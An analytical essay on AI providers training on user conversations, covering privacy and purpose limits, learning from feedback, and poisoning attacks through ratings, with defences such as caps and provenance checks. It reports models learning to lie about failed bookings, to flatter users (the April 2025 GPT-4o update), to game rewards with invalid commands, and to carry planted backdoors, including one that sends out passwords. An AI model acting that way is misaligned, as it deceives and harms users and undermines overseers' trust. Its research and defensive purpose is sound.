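OpenAI had disclosed human review, but not prominently. King and colleagues found the disclosure in the company's policies in 2025, and OpenAI's help pages now list four reasons staff and contractors may read chats, including to improve models if the user has not opted out. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users about this, the company did not answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic also confirmed that it removes account identifiers and then has people review chats from users who allow training, and Google tells Gemini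 users that people review some saved chats.

Removing account details does not make a chat anonymous. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information in chats, and reporters identified at least one person from the material.

### What users say they would accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used contextual integrity to test whether purpose matters to users. Each of 300 American ChatGPT users read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had shared their conversations with another organisation, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, its location, the purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user knew or consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and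 whether they still contained personal details.

Participants disliked most of the scenarios, rating their appropriateness 37.6 on average. The purpose made no detectable difference. Compared with improving the user's experience, training future AI models lowered the rating by 0.4 points and personalising ads by 0.7, differences that could easily be due to chance. Nor did it matter whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company. Ratings fell by 4.2 points if nobody had told the user about the collection, by 2.0 if personal details remained, and by 1.4 if the chats were not anonymous. Ratings were about the same whether users were told about the collection or asked for their consent.

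This is weaker evidence against purpose limitation than it seems. Even keeping the collection secret changed the ratings by only about four points, so many participants may have objected to any sharing and paid little attention to the details. Random combinations also produced some odd scenarios, such as a charitable foundation in China fighting terrorism. More importantly, every scenario involved sharing chats with someone else, and none compared a use with a purpose the provider had announced. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether users mind when a company departs from its declared purpose.

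The same participants were much more protective of their email. On a scale where 50 is neutral, their willingness to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personalized answers averaged 62.9. For email it averaged 16.6, and offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised it only to 24.7. The offers were hypothetical, and people may well decide differently when an assistant offers to clear their inbox.

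Their behaviour with chats gives some reason to expect that. On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. Many users evidently confide in an assistant despite their distrust. But the researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users, so they missed people who avoid it because they distrust it, and they could not measure what participants held back.

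In interviews by Taheri and colleagues, 12 disabled participants tended to describe a need instead of naming a condition, and saved the diagnosis mostly for medical questions. In effect, they set their own purpose limit by telling the assistant only what the task required. They valued not having to repeat themselves when it remembered, but wanted to control where it used the information, how long it kept it and who could see it. Of the eight who discussed having a switch for each message, four did not want one. The group was small and mostly experienced, so the interviews show what some users want but not how common those preferences are.

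Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which the recipient mattered a great deal. For reading sensitive documents, 60% of respondents preferred an AI tool to a human if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI tool if a technology company would receive the images. These results may differ from those of the scenario study because the question concerned one familiar task instead of a long series of invented ones.

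### Health information in chats and memories

Donated conversations show more directly what people disclose. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations collected in February 2026 from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a language model to label health information, and its labels were right in 94% of the 200 cases they checked by hand.

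About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. Most of it was only mildly sensitive, such as diet, exercise or a user's age in a question about fitness. The researchers rated 3.6% of all conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because the user named a hospital or disclosed a stigmatised condition.

Taheri and colleagues also examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of these users. In 95% of cases, the user's preceding message contained no request to remember anything. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they could have missed requests that users worded unusually or made earlier. But a separate study of 80 users, which they cite, found a similar figure, 96%.

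Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory makes the risk worse by turning passing symptoms into permanent traits. Their examples support this. In one, disguised to protect the user, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent cough. However, their totals do not show the same pattern. High-risk entries made up 3.6% of both memories and chats, and symptoms were a smaller share of the health information in memories (4%) than in chats (16%). They found health information in 41% of memories but gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, so much of that information was presumably harmless.

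The study's firmer finding is that ChatGPT usually decided what to keep in memory. Users who mentioned an illness to get one answer had often not asked ChatGPT to use that information in other answers. Opting out of training would not have prevented this, because OpenAI treats memory as a separate setting. The study covers an older memory design, and OpenAI has since introduced one that compiles memories in the background from many conversations. The participants also volunteered their histories, so they may be less guarded than other users.

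### Unpublished research

Users also confide valuable information that isn't personal, such as unpublished research. Some providers now do their own research. Anthropic has set up a life sciences laboratory and announced as an early result that Claude had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The company says its scientists gave Claude only "high-level direction".

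A biologist who discusses unpublished results with Claude may therefore be sharing them with a competitor. Suppose she uses a personal account with training switched on, and Anthropic's laboratory later announces much the same finding. The terms would show that Anthropic was allowed to train on her chats, but not that it did. The similarity would also be weak evidence of copying if both groups were studying the same kind of DNA. Records of the model's training data would be much better evidence, though they would not show whether any staff had read her chats.

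The declared purpose of "improving Claude" is also too broad. It covers both a model that answers biologists' questions better and one that helps Anthropic reach their results first. A researcher who accepts only the first would need a commitment about how Anthropic uses the trained model, and a setting that controls only training data does not provide one.

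## Experiments and a deployment failure in learning from ordinary users

A provider that accepts a narrow purpose gives up whatever it could have learned from conversations outside that purpose. If it may use mailbox exchanges only to improve email drafting, it keeps the benefit of learning from people's corrections to their drafts but loses the benefit of training a general model on the same exchanges. Published experiments give some idea of how large both benefits are. They also show how learning from users can go wrong when nobody is trying to sabotage it.

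### Learning from what users say next

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a model on WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users asked again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail, and in about 1% they expressed satisfaction.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One version of it uses the corrections. The model rewrites a reply that drew feedback, this time with the feedback in view. A separate reward model, which scores replies, compares the two, and the researchers discard any rewrite that scores below the original. They also have a model summarise each user's preferences from her earlier conversations. Training then increases the quantity

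log [p(rewrite) / p₀(rewrite)] − log [p(original) / p₀(original)],

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, considering the conversation and the summary, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The model therefore comes to favour the rewrite more strongly than it did before training.

The other version handles requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, the reward model scores them using the user's summary, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

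Both versions improved the model. An AI judge imitating individual users preferred the starting model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on scored replies. Ten people compared the trained models with the starting model and preferred the trained ones nearly three-quarters of the time. The filter was important because many users give confused or harmful feedback. Without it, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points instead of about 23.

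Control experiments suggest that users' own words and histories contributed only part of this gain. When the model rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback, its win rate reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions, training with user summaries raised the score from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training without them reached 77.0%. Most of the gain on that test evidently came from the reward model and the users' prompts, not from knowing who the users were. Jin and colleagues also report that average scores for maths and science reasoning rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. That training used simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions, so a limit on real users' data would not have affected the result.

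Kleine Buening and colleagues score each token of a reply by how the user's next message changes that token's probability, so they don't need a reward model. An unrelated message barely changes the probabilities, and the model learns almost nothing from it. This means nobody has to label which messages contain feedback.

The gains were mostly small. After training on 14,000 conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on difficult maths and coding prompts. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the maths and coding prompts. These conversations came from a selection rich in feedback, about 3% of WildChat. When the researchers instead trained the larger model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse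 at maths and coding.

Both experiments used general data, meaning conversations on any subject, to improve a general model. A provider limited to improving email drafting could not do this with its users' conversations. The loss seems modest at this scale. Jin and colleagues' rewrites drew on 1,268 people, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users could surely find that many volunteers. But Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations. They did not test this, but if they are right, a provider with a narrow purpose would lose more than these experiments suggest.

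A narrow purpose would be less of a constraint on personalisation. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a model on the reactions of one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 200 interactions, the trained model beat the original in more than 95% of comparisons. For this kind of training, a provider could declare that it uses a person's conversations to adapt the assistant to that person.

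### Learning inside a product

Some of the clearest gains in commercial products come from data about a single task. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, learns from the code programmers finally write. The editor continuously requests suggestions, and for each request the system records the text just before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between these two passages until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats the result as the correct answer. A second model trims this to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal details. The assistant is then trained to produce the remaining code from the text around it.

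Tencent used 50,000 such examples to raise its own programmers' acceptance rate for suggestions from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The team kept refining how it selected and cleaned the data during that time, so the gain reflects that work as well as the data. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

This gain is task-specific, and a declared purpose of improving code completion would preserve it. Dong and colleagues value this data partly because it contains companies' unpublished working knowledge, which no model can learn from the web. The same declared purpose would allow one company's solutions to improve the suggestions its competitors get, which the company might not want even if it is glad to get better suggestions itself.

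Cursor's online training is also specific to coding. Cursor reports that a new version of its suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report smaller improvements in trials with live users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

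Besides fixing the reward that led Composer to ask questions instead of editing, Cursor had to change how its training handled invalid commands. The company originally discarded examples in which the model issued one. Because a discarded example could not lower its reward, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, since people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That is plausible for programming, where users can run the code, but less so for tasks whose outcome the user never sees.

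### Learning from polite users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its work every night for weeks. The models were small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and stored everything they learned in an adapter. Each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts the model would train on that night. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated lives, some a year long, with different kinds of judge.

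Most of the lives took place in a simulated online shop, where the untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp also let five models judge themselves for a year while they could see the user's comments, and their average score at the end was 5.

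Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. It did fairly well with blunt users, but a later version failed badly with polite ones. In one case a shopper asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five lives with this judge trained on one to three such failures and collapsed after the first night.

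Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, the final score tended to be lower when a larger share of the lessons were failed attempts, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. Without the lives judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

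The first night gives a fairer comparison because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a judge that read users' reactions, seven included a failure in the first night's training, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never trained.

A more cautious judge helped for a while. It first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, so it ignored most polite thanks. Four of its five lives stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not know why they declined.

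The same judge did much worse in a customer service simulation, where customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. It read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. After 30 days, the larger model completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. A model trained only on true successes also declined, to 13%, so hidden outcomes were not the only problem. Most of those successes came from airline tasks, and performance on other tasks got worse.

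These were tiny models with simulated users, and in the shop they learned little beyond completing a purchase, so the −0.81 figure shouldn't be applied to a large commercial assistant. The problem with hidden outcomes seems more general, because even a model that reads reactions perfectly cannot learn from them what the user did not know. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to send a letter to her sick brother, and it sends the letter to a colleague instead. If it tells her the letter has gone, she will probably thank it, because she doesn't know who received it.

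### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

People can also approve of an answer that is bad for them, even when they have read it in full. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined the new reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings with other changes, including some to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not report testing the same update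 without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn a thumbs up will tend to do well on them, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

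By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, because a person who keeps returning to an assistant may be well served by it or may have come to rely on being agreed with.

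### Manipulation learned from approval

Researchers had already shown in simulation that training on ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model that had ordinary safety training on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or use violence, and the model learned to provide it.

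Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and give it to them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the false booking confirmations. But the trained model then began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

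These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often, because the researchers designed the users to reward bad behaviour. Results with real users have since been milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot using the heart reactions that people leave on about one reply in a thousand. They built a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, each weighting the predicted hearts differently.

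| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts made the model more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the model had learned to imitate those endings. Helpfulness fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' description of the method as maintaining helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness score comes from a model of paid raters' preferences, so part of the fall may reflect a difference in taste between raters and users. The model predicting hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which a difference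 in taste cannot explain.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported a model that lied about completed tasks or singled out vulnerable users. This is only mildly reassuring, because standard tests failed to detect such targeting in the simulation. In Meta's trial, the largest increases in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and people who use an assistant for these things may be especially easy to influence.

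### Whether ratings can measure an improved product

A provider can predict ratings quite accurately. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95. But a rating mainly records whether someone liked a reply soon after reading it. It is good evidence about tone, length and format, and much weaker evidence about whether a fact is right or whether advice will turn out well. When the woman gives a thumbs up to the draft for her brother, the provider learns that she found it suitable but not whether he found it kind.

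Ratings cannot measure whether a provider has met the purpose "to improve the product", because that purpose includes qualities that users cannot judge when they rate. The April update to ChatGPT looked like an improvement in its user trial, so a provider bound only by that purpose could have claimed to have met it. A limit on which data enter training would not have prevented the failure either, because helping to improve ChatGPT was already a declared use of the ratings, and OpenAI used them for that.

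A narrower purpose makes it easier to choose a suitable measure. A provider improving code completion can check whether suggested code stays in the program, and one improving email drafting can check how much people rewrite drafts before sending them. These measures have faults too. Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, and Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a hasty workaround. The provider would also need a test that is not part of the reward, and it should state in advance which qualities must not get worse. OpenAI moved in this direction after the April update by committing to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if user trials look good.

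## Experiments with hostile user feedback

Even honest ratings can mislead a model, and some users give dishonest ones. In data poisoning, an attacker supplies training data chosen to make the resulting model behave as they want. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. An ordinary user of a commercial assistant has no such control and can only poison the data.

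The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. CNN (2016) reported that it was posting racist and misogynist abuse in less than a day, after what Microsoft called a "coordinated attack". Tay is weaker evidence about learning from users than it seems, because at least some of the abuse came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to say.

Some people now try to spoil AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI, cites the project Poison Fountain and the tool Miasma, which sets traps for programs that collect text from the web. Outsiders would find it harder to detect an attack through ratings, because providers do not publish the ratings they receive. Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from experiments.

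### Planting an answer with an ordinary account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can attack a model just by choosing what to ask and how to rate the replies, even though the model writes the replies. The attacker words a request so that the model is about as likely to give a false answer as its usual one, then rates the false answer up and the usual answer down, and does this many times. When the provider next trains on users' ratings, the false answer becomes more likely, including for people who ask an ordinary question.

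The researchers mainly used a training method called KTO, which learns from single thumbs up or thumbs down ratings. For a reply y to a prompt x, with a rating f of +1 or −1, training tries to reduce the quantity

1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀]), where r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x).

Here p and p₀ are again the reply's probabilities under the model in training and under a frozen copy of the starting model. The term z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall, the constant β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in r, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training makes upvoted replies more probable than they were at the start and downvoted replies less probable. The formula does not depend on whether a reply is true or how the user obtained it.

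The formula also shows why the attacker wants the model to give the false answer about half the time. If the model never gave it, the attacker would have nothing to rate up, and if the model always gave it, the probability could hardly rise. This balance was easy to arrange. One open model gave the planted answer 47% of the time, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 gave it about 43%, so greater capability does not seem to prevent this step.

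Hillel and colleagues tested their attack on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rather than on a live service. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. In one test, the poisoned ratings supported claims about the "wag", an animal the researchers had made up. When asked to choose between a false claim and the correct one, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure after training was 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question that later users would ask.

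The second test concerned false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before training and 81% of the time after. When the researchers included only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

In the third test, the poisoned ratings favoured code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, which could let a criminal intercept the data. When the researchers made ordinary requests for a program, the trained model wrote the insecure version 60% of the time. It also chose the insecure version in 53% of questions that offered both versions, but that is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the free-text result is more informative.

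The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a provider that checked only general ability before a release would have noticed nothing wrong.

### How far the attack reached

False facts rarely appeared when the model had to write its own answer. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers. It repeated the false claims only when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of its answers. A model that picks a false headline from two options but does not produce it unprompted poses a fairly small danger to someone who asks how the market is doing.

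Insecure code was different, probably because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it has already learned is easier than replacing what it has learned with something new. If so, attackers who use ratings would do best to reinforce bad behaviors a model has already learned.

The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, by widening the gap between their probabilities. For the same share of poisoned data, the paper reports 11% for two-way questions, which may be the rate or the increase over the untrained model, and 5% for free text. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but they are much smaller than 65%. It would be fairer to say that the attack still had some effect.

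The researchers only trained models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. They tested no defences and could not examine the safeguards that providers keep private. The results show that ratings alone can plant a behaviour, but not how often this would work against a company watching for it.

### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

The false-news test suggests that a few hostile ratings can influence a model even when a provider has hundreds of millions of users, most of them honest. Stronger evidence comes from other kinds of training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.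 In this case, a certain phrase made the model write gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. They planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

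The explanation is that most honest data do not contradict the poisoned examples. Every poisoned example pushes the model's weights in the same direction, while an honest rating of a recipe or a cover letter pushes them in an unrelated one. A million such honest ratings therefore do little to cancel a hundred poisoned ratings about the same share index. Only honest ratings of similar questions would counteract them. If this is right, an obscure subject should be easier to poison than a popular one, because fewer honest users ask about it.

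The rule has exceptions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to send a user's passwords to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. They varied the number of poisoned and clean examples over 161 training runs. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even when these made up 49% of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that only the share mattered. Their poison was a faint liking for a person, country or religion, spread across ordinary answers, and 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This may be because clean answers to similar questions contradict a faint general bias but never mention a rare trigger.

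It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Anthropic, which took part in the research by Souly and colleagues, cautions that nobody knows whether the near-constant number of poisoned examples holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

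Dilution can still protect a provider that trains on only a sample of its feedback, because the effect of an attack depends on how many poisoned examples enter training, which may be far fewer than the attacker submits. If a provider receives 100 million ratings and trains on a million of them chosen at random, an attacker who submits 100 will on average get one into the training set, and would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 in. OpenAI does not disclose what share of its ratings it trains on, so outsiders cannot tell how much this protects its users.

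### How the training method changes the risk

An attack is harder when the ratings train a reward model and the assistant learns only from that model's scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a hostile rater who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. With only 0.5% of the ratings poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmless reply fell from 75% to 44% when the word appeared. But the attacker had to poison about 5% of the ratings before the assistant reliably misbehaved. While the assistant is being trained, the reward model scores new replies, and the attacker no longer controls those scores.

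Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found similar resistance. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had little effect on an assistant trained through a reward model, although 2% was enough for the attack to succeed under DPO. The attack on the reward-model assistant succeeded when the researchers also poisoned examples in an earlier stage, where the model learns to imitate good answers, even though neither attack worked alone. This matters for a provider that trains on both the text of users' conversations and their ratings, because a single user can supply both. The provider may miss the combined attack if it tests each stage separately.

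The evidence on DPO is mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, and the models learned to prefer the planted reply on nearly all of those pairs but only sometimes produced it for new prompts. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports much stronger effects in models that read both images and text. Poisoning 2% of the pairs made them give misleading answers about whether food was healthy in 48.5% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Those attackers picked the most effective pairs from a large pool. A user who can only rate the assistant's replies could not easily do that.

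Some providers use ratings less directly for reasons other than hostile feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers found that models trained to predict a thumbs up were too biased to serve as a training target. To avoid flattery and similar faults, the developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This should also weaken hostile ratings, since they can influence which reply is selected but cannot decide it alone.

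Researchers have also begun to build defences into training. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports a method that reduced toxic replies to a trigger phrase from 83.5% to zero in one 7-billion-parameter model. However, the method works on triggers, and the attack by Hillel and colleagues needs none because the planted behaviour appears in answer to an ordinary question. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences. It notes that few earlier defences dealt with attackers who aim at one particular behaviour, as opposed to raters who make random mistakes.

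### Two attacks on a coding assistant

A purpose limit could be a security measure as well as a privacy rule, because data that a company may not train on cannot poison its model. Suppose a company offers a coding assistant and declares that it trains on users' conversations and ratings only to improve the code its model writes. Before each update, a classifier filters the rated conversations, keeping only those about programming. One attacker wants the assistant to tell people that share prices have collapsed, and another wants it to write code that skips the security check.

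The filter works well against the false news in its plain form. A conversation about share prices is not about programming, so the classifier should reject it however the attacker rated the reply. Even a classifier that wrongly admitted 5% of such conversations would help, because an attacker would need to submit about 2,000 to get 100 into training, the number that worked in the false-news test.

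An attacker could try to disguise the news as programming, for instance by putting the false headline in a small program as sample data. A classifier that judges whole conversations would probably let this through, but the disguised attack may not achieve much. Hillel and colleagues could seldom get false facts to appear in free text even without disguising them, and a headline that the model has seen only inside programs seems even less likely to come up when someone asks about the market.

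The experiment by Draganov and colleagues is a more serious warning about filters. They had one model write short answers to everyday questions while under instructions to admire, say, the United Kingdom, and then removed every answer that showed this admiration. The remaining answers seemed to teach only concision, so a purpose filter would have classed them as "training for concise answers" and admitted them. Other models trained on them still came to favour the United Kingdom. The researchers tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including a filter model told exactly how the attack worked, and none reliably stopped it.

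An ordinary user would find this attack hard to copy, because the main experiments used only poisoned training data, written by a model the attacker had instructed. A user of a coding assistant supplies a tiny share of the data and cannot change the model's standing instructions. For ratings, the experiments are mainly a reason not to assume that training on a clean-looking data set will change only what the company intended.

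The purpose filter does not stop the insecure-code attack. In every poisoned conversation, a user made a real request for a program and rated the result as good, which is the kind of feedback the company declared it would learn from. This was also the attack that succeeded in free text, and it had more effect in the experiments than the attack the filter stops.

A narrow purpose could make the second attack easier. Suppose a general assistant receives 100 million ratings, five million of them about code, and its provider trains on one million. If the provider samples from all the ratings, it uses one in 100, and an attacker has to submit about 20,000 to get 200 into training. If it may use only the ratings about code and still trains on a million, it uses one in five, and the attacker needs to submit only about 1,000. The effect would be small for a dedicated coding assistant, because its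 users mostly ask about code.

The company could declare a more demanding purpose, such as "better and more secure code". Training on the poisoned ratings would then clearly fall outside that purpose, but a filter that sorts conversations by subject still could not recognise them. The company would have to check the code in every upvoted reply, perhaps with software that detects known security faults. This would be a good defence, but it would work equally well for a company that had declared no purpose.

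The case for purpose limits as a defence is stronger against attempts to distort what a model says about a subject than against attempts to change how it behaves. A general assistant answers questions about medicine, elections and money, and an attacker might want to distort any of those answers. A provider that learns only about code from its users blocks the direct route to all of these subjects, without having to guess which one an attacker will choose. The remaining danger is hostile feedback within the permitted purpose, where the company most wants to learn and its users rely on the result.

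### Caps, provenance checks and delayed releases

| Defence | False financial news | Insecure code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose filter | Stops it unless the attacker disguises it as programming | Admits it | Judges the subject, not the quality of the rating |
| Cap on ratings per account | Makes it more expensive | Makes it more expensive | The attacker can open more accounts or recruit a crowd |
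| Provenance checks | Can expose unusual accounts and dictated replies | The same | Requires the company to keep records about users |
| Holding back updates for testing | Catches it if somebody tests financial questions | Catches it if somebody inspects the code | Hidden triggers can escape the tests |

A cap limits how many ratings from one account can enter training. Hillel and colleagues did not test one, but their results suggest what it would do. With a cap of ten, an attacker who needs 200 poisoned ratings would need 20 accounts instead of one. Unlike a purpose filter, the cap works equally well whatever the attacker wants to plant. It would not affect most honest users, though a programmer who rates suggestions all day would lose some influence.

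The period a cap covers matters for a company that updates its model quickly. The fastest training cycle Cursor reports is five hours. If a company updating at that pace allowed ten ratings per account in each cycle, one account could contribute 48 a day and reach 200 in a little over four days. A cap over several months would be much safer.

Needing twenty accounts is not much of an obstacle if accounts are free. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have reason to misreport their preferences once they understand how a platform combines them, so an attacker who knew about the cap would spread the ratings across accounts. The company could count only paid or long-established accounts, but it would then learn less from new users. Neither a cap nor a mathematical bound on each person's influence would do much against a crowd of real people acting together,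 as the users who provoked Tay did.

Provenance checks trace where a rating came from and how the user obtained the reply. Many new accounts that praise the same odd piece of code would look suspicious. So would a user who repeatedly gets the model to say something by supplying the words for it, although people also do this for innocent reasons, such as proofreading. After an attack, a company that identifies the hostile accounts can use provenance records to remove their ratings and retrain from an earlier version of the model.

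These records conflict with privacy. If a company cuts the link between a chat and its account before training, as Anthropic does, it cannot trace a poisoned example back to the person who supplied it. The company could apply its cap before cutting the link, and replace the account name with a code that only its security staff can reverse. It could also declare in advance that it will use the records this way to prevent misuse.

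Holding back an update gives a company time to examine how training changed the model. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to choose their examples first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. A company that releases a new version every five hours gives up part of this advantage, because it can run automatic tests on each version but has to do any slower investigation while people are already using the model.

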